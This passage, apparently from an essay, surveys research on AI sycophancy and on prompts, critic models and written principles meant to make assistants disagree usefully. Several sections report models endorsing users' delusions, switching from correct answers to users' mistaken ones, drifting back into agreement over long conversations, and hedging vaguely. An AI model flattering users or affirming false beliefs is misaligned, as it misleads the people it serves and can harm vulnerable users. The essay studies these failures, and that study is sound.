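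None of these three experiments followed a real project to its end. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) did compare lawyers' predictions with the outcomes of their actual cases. The lawyers set a goal for each case and estimated their chance of achieving it, and on average they were overconfident. Asking some of them for reasons why they might fail did not make their estimates more accurate. A full premortem, which would have asked them to imagine that they had already failed, might have worked better.

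### Telling an assistant to object

An assistant has no career to risk by disagreeing, but a request for criticism still changes the text it responds to. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad wrote a mild and a strong version of this request for their experiments. The mild version tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to "gently point that out" if something seems wrong. The strong version asks for "useful disagreement", which includes pointing out flawed assumptions, missing evidence and better interpretations. It is closer to appointing a devil's advocate, though it asks for these points only when they are relevant.

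The largest reported success comes from a simulation by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, which Lee describes. They tested eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs, using 16 scenarios drawn from clinical sources. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief to please the user cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. Having the models also check themselves before answering raised the reduction to 77%, removing only about an eighth of the remaining endorsements.

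The 73.8% is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 80% of replies to 21%, or from 10% to under 3%. Since the simulated users were delusional, a model that disputed everything would also have done well. The researchers caution that they did not test real people or show that the instruction prevents harm.

The gains are smaller on ordinary questions of fact. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested versions of Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek on questions where the user stated a mistaken belief. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced how often they switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. In some cases it also made them uncertain about answers they had previously got right, especially DeepSeek and Doubao when they answered without reasoning first. Such uncertainty is not much more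 useful than agreement, just as a manager learns little more from "it's hard to say whether Friday is realistic" than from "It's tight".

Instructions can also make a model worse at recognizing flattery. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) showed twelve older models 75 requests, each with a well-reasoned reply and a flattering one, and asked which reply was better. They then wrote each model an instruction aimed at its typical mistakes. A model easily swayed by emotion might be told to "ignore all user sentiment and focus solely on logical coherence".

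Three of the models had scored 16% or less without the instruction, apparently because they did not answer in the required format. Among the other nine, the instruction lowered accuracy in six, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one. Two of the six got only one more question wrong, but Gemma 2 fell from 70 correct choices to 46. Accuracy may have fallen because the better replies often combined criticism with some sympathy. In the paper's example, a manager asks whether to give a struggling employee an undeserved good review, and the better reply begins by accepting that the employee's circumstances deserve compassion. A model told to ignore sentiment might have rated that reply lower.

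Pandey and colleagues also tried changing a small Qwen model's internal activity directly, without any instruction. Its wrong choices fell from 15 out of 45 to about 11, but the number attributed to hedged agreement, which uses cautious wording to avoid open disagreement, rose from four to about seven. These numbers are very small, but they fit the Chinese study's finding that discouraging agreement can produce vagueness instead of a clear correction.

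### Instructions that wear off

An instruction may stop working as a conversation continues. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran a small test with simulated delusional users, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling the model to "be honest" on the fourth turn made it push back openly. When the simulated user returned to the delusion, the model went back to affirming it within a few turns. Telling the model that its replies had made the user more confident, or having it assess its own conduct, had the same short-lived effect.

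The model correctly criticized the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation. Luthra's explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh several turns of agreement. Luthra did not test this explanation. Researchers could do so by replacing the earlier replies with neutral ones and seeing whether the correction lasts. They could also compare an instruction given once with one repeated before every reply.

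Researchers at MIT and Penn State found that personalization features, which store information about the user, often made models more agreeable over long conversations or more likely to mirror the user's point of view (MIT, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). A challenge prompt that works in a single exchange could therefore fail for a manager who has used the same assistant for months.

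### A second model as critic

Luthra's result suggests having a second model, one that hasn't taken part in the conversation, criticize the draft answer. The company could show it the test log and the draft, but not the manager's hopes or the assistant's earlier replies. Without the log, the second model would be in the same position as the devil's advocate from sales.

A model asked to find faults does better when it is told what to look for. When Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a method based on known kinds of false claim, it caught more false claims and fewer of its accusations were wrong. Wrong accusations matter because a model told to object might invent faults to satisfy the request.

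Suppose two critics review the same 100 release plans, 30 of which have a serious fault. The first objects to all 100, so it catches every faulty plan, but only 30% of its objections are right and the manager learns nothing from them. The second objects to 24 of the faulty plans and 7 of the sound ones. It misses six faulty plans, but about 77% of its objections are right. A test that counts only the faults found would score the first critic higher.

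A fair test would therefore include sound work as well as faulty work. Researchers could give the critic one log with eleven failed tests and another in which every test passed. The critic would succeed if it objected to the Friday date in the first case, citing the failures, and raised no serious objection in the second. The researchers should also check whether the manager made a better decision, since a manager could easily miss a correct objection at the bottom of a list of twenty quibbles.

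### Whether sincerity matters for a machine

Nemeth's participants responded less to an objection when they knew that someone had ordered it. A user who types "argue against me" also knows that the objection was ordered, and may dismiss it as a performance. Users may dismiss an assistant's unprompted objections too. Tomaino found that people argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind, which resembles Nemeth's complaint about role-players. Researchers could test whether users discount objections they know were ordered by repeating Nemeth's comparison with an assistant. They would show all users the same objections and tell only half the users that the assistant had been instructed to object.

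Sincerity should matter less when the objection contains a fact the user can check. If the assistant replies that eleven tests failed, the manager can check the log, no matter who asked for the objection. Nemeth's compensation case included no such fact, so participants had more reason to ask whether the dissenter meant it. The distinction between assigned and sincere dissent is therefore more likely to carry over to advice about strategy or a quarrel than to status reports.

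A devil's advocate has to object even to a good plan, while a sincere dissenter objects only on finding something wrong. An assistant can act like a sincere dissenter, even without convictions, if its objections depend on the evidence. When asked "What in this log would prevent a Friday release?", it can answer "nothing", but when told to argue against a Friday release, it has to object whatever is in the log.

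### Principles written into training

Developers can also try to make candor a model's default, so that users don't have to ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 Model Spec that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". A developer can use such a document to write example answers and grade the model's replies.

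A written principle has little effect if the rest of the training works against it. About two months after publishing that sentence, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings. Luthra's main test model, a Claude model, still drifted back to affirming delusions.

Principles can also conflict. Most developers want an assistant to be both supportive and honest, and the criteria for "social harmony" in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study show how an attractive value can reward false agreement. Anthropic's phrase at least gives honesty priority, since it allows tact to change the wording but not the content. To measure the effect of such passages, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, then test both over long conversations and on users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

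### Who has to ask

Premortems and challenge prompts both depend on someone asking for disagreement, whether a leader who calls the premortem or the person who writes the prompt. Lee suggests that users facing a decision first ask for the strongest argument against their view, or list their options without revealing which they prefer. Lee presents these as rules of thumb, not experimental findings, and warns that a user can easily get a token objection and move on.

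The people who most need criticism may be the least likely to request it. A user with a delusion has no reason to tell the assistant not to reinforce it, so an instruction like the one in the Georgia Tech simulation would have to come from the company that runs the assistant. Many people already use assistants in conversations where they may need criticism. Lee cites a South Korean survey in which 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counseling. Of those, 17.8%, or about 80 people, said they had followed its advice in making a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner.

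Lee proposes that companies let users choose how much an assistant challenges them, but have it hold back from agreeing by default in counseling and important decisions. Companies may hesitate, because users tend to like agreement. In a workplace, the employer that provides the assistant can write the instruction once for everybody, so that the manager gets the list of failed tests even without wanting it.
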